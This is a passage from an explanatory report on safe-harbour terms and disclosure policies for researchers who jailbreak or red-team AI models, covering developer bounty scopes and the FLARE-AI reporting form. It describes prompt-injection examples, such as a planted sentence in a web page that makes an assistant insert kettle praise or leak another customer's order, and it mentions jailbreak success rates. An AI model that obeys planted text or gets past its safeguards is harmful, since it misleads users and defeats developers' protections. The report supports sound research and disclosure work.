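Without rules of conduct, a safe harbour would protect people who damaged a service or read its customers' messages. Most of the rules for software also make sense for AI systems. Researchers must stay within the policy's scope, avoid disrupting the service, leave other people's data alone and report what they find. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers should keep a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

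Safe harbours commonly limit how far researchers may exploit a flaw, and this rule fits language models badly. Anthropic asks researchers not to exploit a vulnerability beyond what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists, and IBM tells them to stop once they have established that one exists, in its safe harbour policy of February 2025. A single success can prove that a gallery shows private albums, but a model's answers vary, so the student may need 20 attempts to show that a jailbreak works reliably. A strict reader could count the last 19 as unnecessary exploitation, so Lantern should say how many repetitions it considers reasonable.

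In 2024, a Cohere rule designed for model testing allowed adversarial attacks on the company's models if testers immediately reported any forbidden output and used it only to document the results responsibly.

Researchers also make mistakes. disclose.io's template covers "accidental, good-faith violations" of the policy, which would protect a student who briefly saw another customer's name and reported it. Without that allowance, she could lose all her protection over one mistake.

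A safe harbour that requires coordinated disclosure is unlikely to help a researcher who deliberately publishes first. Microsoft has a safe harbour, but a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched Windows vulnerabilities along with code to exploit them. Microsoft argued that the researcher had not followed its disclosure process, and critics accused the company of threatening a criminal investigation. The case was one of 75 incidents listed in the disclose.io archive *Research Threats* in July 2026. The archive's compilers support legal protection for researchers, and other people may judge some of its cases differently.

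### Who decides, and whether the promise can change

In its June 2026 policy, Anthropic says it will "generally presume" good faith if a researcher follows its rules, which is some reassurance. But the safe harbour still applies only if she made a good-faith effort "in our sole determination", the phrase that Longpre and colleagues criticised. GitHub likewise reserves the "sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith.

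HackerOne advises that the company and the researcher try to agree on this decision, and consult accepted research practices if they cannot. But it doesn't say who should decide if they still disagree. In a lawsuit, a judge could decide, unless the company has reserved the decision for itself. Deleting "sole" and the words around it would therefore improve many policies. Account disputes need a faster reviewer, because a researcher cannot wait for a court to restore an account she uses every day.

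A company might also withdraw its promise after seeing what a researcher has found. HackerOne therefore advises that a safe harbour "may not be removed retroactively". Anthropic's protection is narrower, and keeps the earlier policy in force only for vulnerabilities disclosed before a policy change. It does not protect someone who has finished testing but has not yet sent her report, so Lantern's clause refers to research already done.

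### HackerOne's text for AI research

HackerOne (2026) announced its AI safe harbour on 20 January 2026. It complements the company's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor*, a standard text from 2022 that protects research into a "security flaw or vulnerability" and uses almost the same definition of good faith as the US Justice Department. The newer text also covers tests of a model's behaviour, robustness and unintended outputs, and of ways to bypass its safeguards. HackerOne cites the memo by Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations behind the new text, so the 2024 proposal had some influence on the wording now available to companies.

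Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, explained why a separate text was needed in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. She said the Justice Department's charging policy had helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI, and Cohen argued that without it, companies should offer the protection themselves.

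A company can adopt either text or both. HackerOne switches on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes, but a company has to opt in to the AI version. Once it does, its programme page displays a badge and the full text, and only HackerOne's staff can switch the AI version off.

The AI safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which excludes a rented model. Adopting it also does not expand the programme's scope. A company could display the badge while listing only its website as a target, and a researcher might not know whether she was allowed to test the chatbot.

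The text also covers only research reported "while this program is active", so it may not protect a researcher who finds nothing to report or who finishes after the programme closes. It isn't clear whether a paused programme counts as active. That could matter often, because pwnkit found that 135 of the 590 HackerOne programmes it examined in May 2026 had paused new reports.

There is little public evidence that companies have adopted the AI version. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's article names an adopter. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but the fields for both safe harbours are empty in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty. This might mean that Anthropic had not adopted them or that nobody had recorded its choice. The bounty's policy uses Anthropic's own safe harbour and puts jailbreaks out of scope.

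Anthropic's older disclosure programme, now closed, shows the risk of relying on badges. HackerOne's data marked it as protected by the Gold Standard, but the programme's own text gave Anthropic sole power to determine good faith, which HackerOne advises against. The two conflicted, and a researcher would have had no rule for choosing between them.

### Three texts compared

disclose.io's template, HackerOne's AI text and Anthropic's disclosure policy differ most on the clauses that matter to someone testing a model. HackerOne's column includes its published guidance as well as the text of its promise.

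| Clause | disclose.io | HackerOne, for AI | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Not mentioned | Covered | Excluded, though reports are welcome |
| Authorisation | Yes, under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws | Yes | No, only a promise not to take legal action |
| Terms of service | Limited waiver | Limited exemption | No waiver |
| Accounts | No promise | Not among the commitments it announced | No promise |
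| Outside lawsuits | Will make the researcher's compliance known | Will support the researcher | No promise |
| Judge of good faith | Not stated | Not the company alone | Anthropic alone |
| Later changes | Not stated | No retroactive withdrawal | Earlier reports keep the earlier terms |

disclose.io's template would need only a small change to protect AI testers, because a company could replace "vulnerability research" with a broader phrase and leave the other clauses almost as they are. It would still need rules on disputes and accounts. Anthropic's policy has useful details that a safe harbour alone would lack, such as a promise to acknowledge reports within three business days. As legal protection for jailbreak testing, it is the weakest of the three.

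### What developers have changed since 2024

OpenAI made the clearest early change by adding "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, and it has since launched a bounty for safety flaws. But a year after the original audit, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

Anthropic had no bug bounty in the 2024 comparison but now runs one for its infrastructure and code. It also asks people to report jailbreaks by email, but its disclosure policy lists usersafety@anthropic.com and its bounty rules list modelbugbounty@anthropic.com. Anthropic has made jailbreaks easier to report, but it hasn't clearly protected the people who test for them.

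The EU's code of practice has since added protection from retaliation, but mainly for evaluators whom developers have chosen. This fits a broader preference for selected testers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work, and that some may work only five to ten hours a year.

### Would attackers pose as researchers?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been testing it. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on a later review of what the person did. A user who sold the forbidden output or never reported the jailbreak would fail the conditions, even if he claimed to be testing the model.

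That answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court considers the evidence after the event, but it works less well for account suspensions. Lantern has to decide whether to block a suspicious user while he is still using the model, before it can know whether he will send a report. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour. Under their scheme, a developer could still suspend an account first and restore it after an appeal, so researchers would gain a fair way to recover an account but no guarantee of keeping it.

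Judging conduct afterwards also cannot undo harm. Someone could extract dangerous biological information, report the jailbreak and keep the information. Klyman and colleagues answer the general worry by claiming that safety testing adds no safety risks, because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. This goes too far, because spreading dangerous instructions to more people can cause harm even if a hostile government could already obtain them.

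Still, a safe harbour probably adds little to this danger. Someone seeking such information for an attack is unlikely to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit, and a promise not to sue doesn't require Lantern to switch off its filters. Lantern could also require advance approval for tests on the most dangerous topics. Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but they concede that the question needs more empirical study.

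### What no company can promise

Lantern can give up only its own legal claims. disclose.io's template limits its promise to claims "under the control of the organization", and GitHub warns researchers that other companies may sue them or contact the police.

Lantern also cannot bind prosecutors or make unlawful material legal. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to separately protect testing that might involve illegal output, either by statute or by a published charging policy.

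Lantern also can't promise complete confidentiality. GitHub treats reports as confidential but warns that a court could order it to hand over information despite its objections. Researchers should assume that someone outside the company might read what they send.

### One jailbreak under two policies

Suppose a doctoral student tests whether a chatbot's safeguards stop it from insulting users. Over three evenings, she types 300 prompts by hand into her own account and finds a jailbreak that works about half the time. The company suspends the account on the third evening. She reports the jailbreak the next morning and hopes to publish her results.

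If the chatbot is Anthropic's Claude, the June 2026 disclosure policy offers her little clear protection. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, and its safe harbour covers only research done "in accordance with" the policy. She could argue that by inviting reports of jailbreaks Anthropic had accepted that people would look for them, but Anthropic has reserved the right to decide whether she qualifies. It also doesn't promise to restore her account. She would report the insult by email, because Anthropic's form is for universal jailbreaks.

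It is also unclear whether she may publish. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability until they have received written notice from the company. Its policy excludes her kind of flaw, so that rule may not apply to her, but ignoring it would weaken any claim that she had followed the policy.

Now suppose the chatbot is Lantern's, and Lantern has adopted HackerOne's AI text and put the chatbot in scope. Lantern has authorised her testing and exempted it from the relevant terms of service. It has also promised not to sue or report her, and to support her if another company brings a claim over the authorised research. If Lantern thinks she acted in bad faith, HackerOne's guidance calls for the two of them to try to agree.

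The exemption removes Lantern's most obvious reason for suspending her, but she may still have no account, because HackerOne's announcement includes no commitment to reinstate researchers.

In both cases she would have done better to write to the company before the first evening. Anthropic provides an address, disclosure@anthropic.com, for researchers who are unsure whether their plans fit its policy. Written approval that described her test and named her account would have protected her better than either policy alone.

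## Which AI flaws developers accept

Even when a researcher has permission to test a model, whether the developer wants her results depends on the scope of its disclosure policy. Most companies that build AI products have no policy that mentions AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 of these companies. USENIX Security published the study in 2026, but the policies it examines date from August 2025 or earlier, and several large developers have changed their rules since.

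### The policies of 264 companies

Piao and colleagues took the companies from AI product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for policies in FireBounty's directory of security.txt files, on three bounty platforms, through search engines and on the companies' websites. For 96 companies (36 per cent), they found no way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address. They may have missed some contacts, but an ordinary finder would probably miss them too.

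The other 168 companies supplied one policy document each, after the team merged duplicates. Some of these were only an email address and a few lines of text. Of the 264 companies, 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws. Nearly half of the companies that make AI models did.

The team sorted all 264 companies into three profiles:

| Profile | Companies | What someone with an AI flaw would find |
|---|---|---|
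| Proactive | 46 | Rules for AI flaws, or a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 | A policy or contact that does not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | No channel at all (96 companies) or an explicit refusal of AI reports (7) |

The names of the profiles are a little misleading. Most "restrictive" companies have not restricted anything, because they have no reporting channel. A "silent" company may still fix an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, patched a prompt injection that let an outsider run code, although its policy did not mention AI. Eight of the "proactive" companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, took AI reports only through an unpaid side channel at the time. The totals also don't quite match, since the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refused AI reports add up to 53 companies that addressed AI, not 48.

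Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67 per cent had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. Companies with long, detailed policies are more likely to include both, so this difference doesn't show that thinking about AI leads a company to protect researchers. The clause may also protect only ordinary security research, as Anthropic's does.

The counts of what each policy accepted or excluded are more useful to someone who has already found a flaw. In the table below, model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

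| Kind of flaw | Policies that accepted it | Policies that excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Only 11 policies took a position on jailbreaks, so if one company reversed its position, the acceptance rate would move by nine percentage points. The counts are also safer to use than the paper's percentages, because Piao and colleagues give the acceptance rate for harmful output as 45 per cent in one place and 42 in another, and the rate for hallucinations as both 17 and 14 per cent.

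The numbers are small, but they show a clear pattern. Companies readily accepted flaws they had defined by the damage to security, such as one customer reading another's data. They were less consistent about flaws named after a technique, and least willing to accept complaints about what a model writes. One finding can fit more than one of these descriptions. If the student uses text planted in a web page to make Lantern's assistant reveal another customer's order, she has found both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to data. She should begin her report with the exposed order. If she had found only a jailbreak that produces text, she would have no such damage to report.

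The team also compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on news coverage, which probably exaggerates the share of misinformation. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems through separate reporting systems, but do not ask companies to add them to their bounties.

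### Six large developers in 2026

The most recent evidence on six of the largest developers comes from several dates:

| Developer | Date of evidence | Jailbreaks | Related flaws it accepts | Route for excluded flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | Excluded | Security and abuse flaws in AI products, but not prompt injections as such | Feedback tools inside the product |
| Meta | August 2026 | Excluded | Ordinary security flaws, such as access to other users' accounts | Unclear |
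| Microsoft (Copilot) | April 2026 rules, May copy | Mostly excluded | Prompt injections that affect the security of other users | "AI derived harm" option in its reporting portal |
| xAI | February and August 2026 | Excluded from the bounty | Ordinary product security flaws | safety@x.ai |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | Excluded from the public bounty, but sometimes accepted in private campaigns | Prompt injections that hijack another person's agent at least half the time | Case-by-case review of some other flaws |
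| Anthropic | June and August 2026 | Accepted for certain weapons risks and for cyberattacks | Security flaws in its infrastructure and code | Email for other jailbreaks |

The entries for Meta and Anthropic, and the later one for xAI, draw on *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Their experience makes them well informed, but they are not neutral, because they are campaigning for developers to accept more reports.

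Google is the clearest case of a developer that considered rewarding jailbreak reports and decided against it. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced the company's separate reward programme for AI products in *How we're securing the AI frontier* on 6 October 2025. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google said that it cared about these problems but that a reward programme was the wrong way to handle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google directed researchers to its in-product feedback tools instead.

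Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. They could give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement and had no way to track the report. A separate form for unlawful content carried a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool let them describe a jailbreak method. That is a serious gap for universal jailbreaks, where the method matters much more than any single answer.

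Microsoft decides which flaws to accept based on who is harmed. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injections "that do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker", along with attempts to extract the system prompt and problems with content. These exclusions cover most jailbreaks, though Microsoft does not use the word. Its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot also excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft tells finders to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, which sends some people who found a problem in Copilot to a different company.

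OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. The programme excludes jailbreaks that only lead a model to use rude language and those that return information anyone could easily find with a search engine. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. For some dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, OpenAI runs private campaigns that researchers must apply to join.

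Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks in two areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, testers must be accepted into a bounty programme. For cyberattacks, anyone can report jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 through an unpaid programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open programme to outside pressure, after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities.

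An address for jailbreak reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will deal with them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. He included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that developers may fear creating a record that could help someone sue them, but understaffing would explain the lack of a human reply equally well.

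### The reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues also collected companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies cited the lack of a demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said such flaws could not be reproduced, and two said they could not patch them. These counts cover every kind of excluded AI flaw, but all four reasons could apply to jailbreaks.

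Google's version of the first reason was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is true of the limerick, which the student asked for and nobody else saw. It is a poor description of a jailbreak that gives a poisoner working instructions. The user is then the attacker, rather than the victim as is usual in ordinary security, and the people in danger may never use the service.

Google could reply that the poisoner might have found the same instructions online. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, including answers already available on the web. The exclusion was still in a March 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. This filter is sensible, but it excludes only jailbreaks that add nothing to a web search. The argument about the user's own session fails for a jailbreak that gives an attacker real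 additional help. A developer can accept reports of such jailbreaks and refuse limericks, as Anthropic does for some weapons risks.

The objection about reproduction is stronger, because one alarming answer may be a fluke. Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". But a developer can ask for a minimum success rate instead. For OpenAI to accept a prompt injection that hijacks another person's agent, the attack must work at least 50 per cent of the time.

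OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a finder should make, which matters when a flaw's success rate is near the threshold. If a prompt injection works half the time and the finder tries it 20 times, she has about a 41 per cent chance of seeing fewer than ten successes. She could then abandon a valid report, or OpenAI's staff could reject it after repeating her test.

A 50 per cent threshold would also work badly for jailbreaks, because someone using a jailbreak can keep trying, whereas someone who plants a prompt injection may get only one chance with each victim. A jailbreak that works one time in ten has about an 88 per cent chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. A low success rate is therefore a weak reason to refuse a report of a jailbreak on a dangerous subject.

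Developers also argue that they have no direct way to fix a jailbreak. OpenAI made this point about model flaws in general, and Google said that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". The best reply is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. If they are right, a single report could help developers block many jailbreaks besides the one reported.

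They make this claim in passing, though, and give no figures for how much of a class stays blocked or how many harmless requests are blocked too. The claim is also compatible with Google's statement, since a filter could stop one class of jailbreaks and leave the model open to others. But software companies fix individual bugs even though they expect others to remain, so an incomplete remedy is a weak reason to refuse all reports. It is a better reason not to pay for each small variation on a jailbreak the developer already knows about.

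Finally, some companies regard the behaviour as normal. Skyscanner, a travel search company, said that some issues are "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Piao and colleagues make a comparison that supports this view, pointing out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter. But a spell-checker does not write the letter, and its maker has not usually promised that it will refuse abusive ones. AI developers do train their models to refuse certain requests, and often say so publicly. When a model then complies with such a request, the developer can hardly call that the intended behaviour. The open questions are exactly what the developer promised and who should judge whether the model's behaviour falls short of it.

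### Judging a flaw against the model card

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which defines a flaw by the model's stated intent and scope. Whether a problem counts as a flaw therefore depends on what the developer has written about the model, whereas the CVE system uses one definition of a vulnerability for every product.

The developer would write its intentions in a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and limitations. Under the proposal, the card has to cover the whole system, including any filters around the model, and has two main parts:

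- **Intent** is a statement of what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. One of the paper's examples is an image generator that promises pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. Another is a malware detector that promises to flag no more than one harmless file in a thousand.
- **Scope** in this proposal means the limits of the system, including known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within a year. A developer could state, for example, that its model has no protections and that prompt injections therefore do not count.

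The same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and not in another. A hateful reply breaks the developer's promise for a children's chatbot, but probably not for a base model, which the developer expects other companies to adapt before use.

A finder would submit the inputs she used and the outputs the system should not have produced. The developer first checks whether her data support her claim, then whether the behaviour breaks the promises in the card. It may reject the report if either check fails, or ask for more data if her sample is too small or unrepresentative.

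If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. Cattell and colleagues consider this appeal essential because the developer is often the only party able to verify a flaw. The panel could examine confidential data that the developer would not show the finder, and could overrule the developer. Cattell and colleagues expect most cases to end before reaching the panel, as they do in the CVE system.

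Software would handle much of the routine checking. Each report contains structured inputs and outputs, so the software could run the inputs again and compare the new outputs with the reported ones. It would also keep the inputs and repeat the test on new versions in case the flaw returned. Rerunning the inputs addresses the objection about reproduction better than a screenshot can, provided the software makes enough attempts to allow for random variation.

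The main difficulty is that developers would write the standard they are judged by. A company could promise very little, or list every embarrassing weakness as a known limitation, and very few reports would then qualify. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for a purpose missing from its card, that purpose would come into scope. But they do not specify how many people are enough, and the panel would have no power over a developer that declined to take part.

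Model cards were also too uneven for the scheme when the paper was written. The paper describes Meta's card for Llama 2 as extensive, but Mistral's card for one of its models as too sparse to use. It explains how the process should work but contains no results, because the trial planned for the DEF CON 32 hacker conference had not yet taken place.

### A flaw that one transcript cannot prove

The proposal is most useful for flaws that appear only across many conversations. Suppose Lantern's model card promises equally good mortgage advice whatever the customer's name. The student sees the assistant discourage one customer from applying for a loan, although it encouraged another with the same finances and a different surname. Her two transcripts prove very little, because the assistant might have given the same customer different answers on different days.

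She therefore sends the same question 200 times under each surname, starting a new conversation every time. The figures here are invented:

| | First surname | Second surname |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200 | 200 |
| Times the assistant discouraged the customer | 30 (15 per cent) | 50 (25 per cent) |

If the surname made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in only about one test in 80. With 20 conversations per surname and the same percentages, the counts would be three and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every answer in her data could look fine on its own, because the flaw, if there is one, is the difference between the two rates.

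Lantern could still fairly object that the student might have tried 80 pairs of surnames and reported only the pair with the widest gap. With that many pairs, she could expect about one result like this from an unbiased assistant. Cattell and colleagues worry that such selective sampling may make a report on bias itself biased. She can answer the objection by choosing the surnames in advance and reporting every pair she tested. Lantern can also run her pair again in new conversations, where a gap that arose by chance would probably shrink or disappear.

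Whether her results show a flaw also depends on the wording of the card. They are compatible with a true gap of about 2 to 18 percentage points. If Lantern had promised equal treatment with no margin, her results would be good evidence of a flaw. If it had promised to keep any gap below five points, she would need more data, perhaps 500 conversations per surname if the difference stayed at ten points. If the card did not mention fairness or names, Lantern could reject the report however wide the gap was, unless the panel decided that mortgage advice had become a common use.

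Most of the six developers' public programmes would have no obvious place for her report. Microsoft's "AI derived harm" option is probably the closest fit. OpenAI might consider the report under its case-by-case exception, but only if she could point to "actionable, discrete remediation steps". She can't work out what to change from a difference between two averages.

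## The report form and its route to every affected party

The report on mortgage advice would need hundreds of conversations as evidence, but most flaws take less work to document. Suppose the student plants a sentence in a recipe page on her own website. When she asks Lantern's assistant to summarise the page, the summary ends with praise for a brand of kettle. Lantern accepts reports of prompt injections, and she finds the form through its security.txt file. Lantern's staff can reproduce the flaw only if she describes what she did in enough detail.

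### What a useful report contains

Her report could be as short as this (the figures are invented):

| Part | What the student writes |
|---|---|
| System | Lantern chat assistant on the website, free account, version not shown |
| Time and place | 5 October 2026, 14:00 to 16:00 UTC, from Germany |
| Settings | Defaults, memory off, a new conversation for each attempt |
| Expected behaviour | A summary of the recipe |
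| Actual behaviour | A summary that ends by recommending a kettle the recipe never needed |
| Steps | Give the assistant the attached test page and ask for a summary |
| Rate | 28 of 40 attempts (70 per cent, 95 per cent interval 55 to 82). With the planted sentence removed, 0 of 40 |
| Harm | None so far. Someone could use the same weakness to put false advice into summaries |
| Others affected | A second company's assistant, in 9 of 20 attempts (45 per cent, interval 26 to 66). No others tried |
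| Public status | Unpublished. She would like to publish after 45 days |
| Evidence | The test page, all 100 replies and the conversation identifiers |

The model's name alone would not be enough, for reasons developers gave to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose paper *FLARE-AI* describes a shared reporting system for AI flaws. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Its behaviour could differ across any of these. The student's location also matters because developers' legal duties vary by country.

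She doesn't know the version, so the exact time is the best substitute. The conversation identifiers let Lantern's staff find her attempts in their logs and see which model and filters handled them, if Lantern keeps those records.

The rate needs a range because another 40 attempts would probably give a slightly different count. She can calculate a 95 per cent interval with the Wilson formula, where n is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeeded and z is 1.96:

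```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For 28 successes in 40 attempts, the interval is about 55 to 82 per cent. If she had stopped at 14 successes in 20, the rate would still be 70 per cent, but the interval would be wider, from 48 to 85 per cent. A developer with a 50 per cent threshold, like the one in OpenAI's safety bounty, could reasonably doubt that the flaw qualified.

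The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects the next, which is why she starts a new conversation each time. She should also decide on the number of attempts in advance, because if she stops when the count looks impressive, the interval will make the flaw look more reliable than it is.

The 40 attempts without the planted sentence are a control. The assistant favoured a kettle in none of them, so it is unlikely to favour kettles by default, although a true rate of up to about 9 per cent is still compatible with zero in 40.

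### Twelve reporting systems compared

If the student wants to tell everyone affected, she has to write the same report several times. Longpre, who also led the 2024 safe-harbour proposal, and his co-authors compared 12 reporting systems, including one each from Anthropic and Google and two from OpenAI. The others came from CERT/CC, CISA, the research organisation MITRE, Mozilla's AI bug bounty 0DIN, three public databases of AI failures, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's is a framework that some governments use internally, so only the other 11 were forms that the public could fill in.

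Seven of them show how much the forms varied:

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |

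A longer form does not necessarily collect more kinds of information. CERT/CC's form had at least twice as many fields as Google's but covered only one more kind. The team looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have changed since. Anthropic, for instance, now directs finders to a different form.

Longpre and colleagues drew five problems from the comparison and from their conversations with researchers:

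- Researchers often could not find the right form. Many did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even fewer AI researchers knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.
- It was hard to tell what each form covered. Some accepted only vulnerabilities and others only harm that had already happened, and they sorted flaws into incompatible categories.
- The forms collected different information and often omitted what staff need most. Few asked for the product and access route as well as the model. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public or soon would be, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.
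- Reports tended to stay with whoever received them, and there was no shared format that software could read.
- Almost no form explained what to do about material that is illegal to possess.

On the fourth problem, the comparison credits eight of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's, with having a process for sharing and coordination. But the team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

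Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, their announcement of the new system, that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take the finder a day or more. They did not time anyone, but the estimate is plausible for forms with 20 or 30 fields.

### What 49 experts wanted from a shared form

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is meant to connect the existing reporting systems, so that a finder can fill in one form and send it to several of them. The idea grew out of a 2024 workshop, and *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented an earlier call by 34 authors for shared reporting and coordination. Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and four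 for CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. The largest group was 14 academics, 12 of them from universities that also employed some of the paper's authors.

People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more detail. The team settled on a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required, that shows each reporter only the relevant ones. By the team's count, the form can collect 22 kinds of information, more than any of the 12 systems the team examined.

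Many of the experts' other suggestions concerned wording. An early draft had a field called "policy violations", which sounded as if the reporter was confessing to breaking the rules, so the team renamed it "potential policy violations". A finder who has just broken a developer's terms to test its model may well notice this small change.

Academics pointed out that a single severity rating mixes harm to individuals with harm to society. A model that flatters its users, for example, may do little harm to any one of them but a lot across millions, so the form now has a separate rating for each. Contact details became optional, and reporters who don't know which model they used can select "unknown".

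Security researchers used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, which is a better test than asking for opinions. But the team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Nearly all the organisations consulted were North American or European, so the form may not suit reporters elsewhere as well.

### From three questions to a machine-readable report

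A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear and whether the report is classified as a hazard, a vulnerability, a security incident or a real-world incident. For the kettle, the student answers no, yes and no, which should make it a vulnerability report. If she answered no to the second question, she would not have to describe what an attacker needs.

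She can download the finished report as JSON, a common text format for labelled data, or as JSON-LD, which also links each label to a shared definition. Using field names from the sample that Longpre and colleagues published, and leaving out the header, part of her report might look like this:

```
{
  "@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
  "schema:name": "AI Flaw Report: Lantern chat assistant",
  "schema:description": "Summary ends with planted praise for a kettle",
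  "flare:aiSystem": [{
    "@type": "schema:SoftwareApplication",
    "name": "Lantern chat assistant (website)",
    "version": "unknown"
  }],
  "flare:severity": "low",
  "flare:classification": {
    "flare:realWorldHarm": false,
    "flare:maliciousUse": true,
    "flare:csamInvolved": false
  },
  "flare:evidence": {
    "flare:stepsToReproduce": "See test page. 28 of 40 attempts, 0 of 40 in control."
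  },
  "flare:disclosure": {
    "flare:intent": "Yes",
    "flare:channels": ["Lantern"]
  }
}
```

Labels that begin with "schema:" come from Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use, and those that begin with "flare:" are the project's own. Because the system has its own labelled entry, software can look up its maker and suggest that company as a recipient. Other software can convert the report for CERT/CC or the AI Vulnerability Database, or into the fields of a CVE record.

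The sample is weakest on how often the flaw occurs, which it describes only as "uncommon", with no count of attempts. A count could go under "statistical validation metrics", which the paper lists among the optional fields, but a hurried reporter could leave it out. The student therefore puts her count in the steps, where a person will read it even if software does not.

### Material that is unlawful to hold

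If a reporter answers yes to the third question, FLARE-AI stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities. Child-safety experts and developers had warned that a reporting form could spread illegal images, because people would attach them as evidence. They also warned that reporters might file such a case under several headings, so choosing "harms to children" or "human rights" in a later step triggers the same guidance as "sexualization".

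The experts had recommended sending the evidence to a body such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and filing a separate report with FLARE-AI that named the model but contained no sensitive material. The team instead chose to have the form block these reports entirely. This is safer for the reporter and the project, but the developer may not learn of its model's problem through FLARE-AI. The paper is slightly inconsistent, because a passage in its appendix lists NCMEC as an automatic destination for reports that the form is supposed to block.

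The screening question covers only this kind of material. The three opening questions give no equivalent warning to a British tester whose transcript contains information useful to a terrorist, so she would have to know the law herself.

### Which organisations receive the reports

On the last page, the student sees a list of suggested recipients and can change it. According to the paper, she can choose from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases, and FLARE-AI sends the report to them by email or through a direct connection between computer systems.

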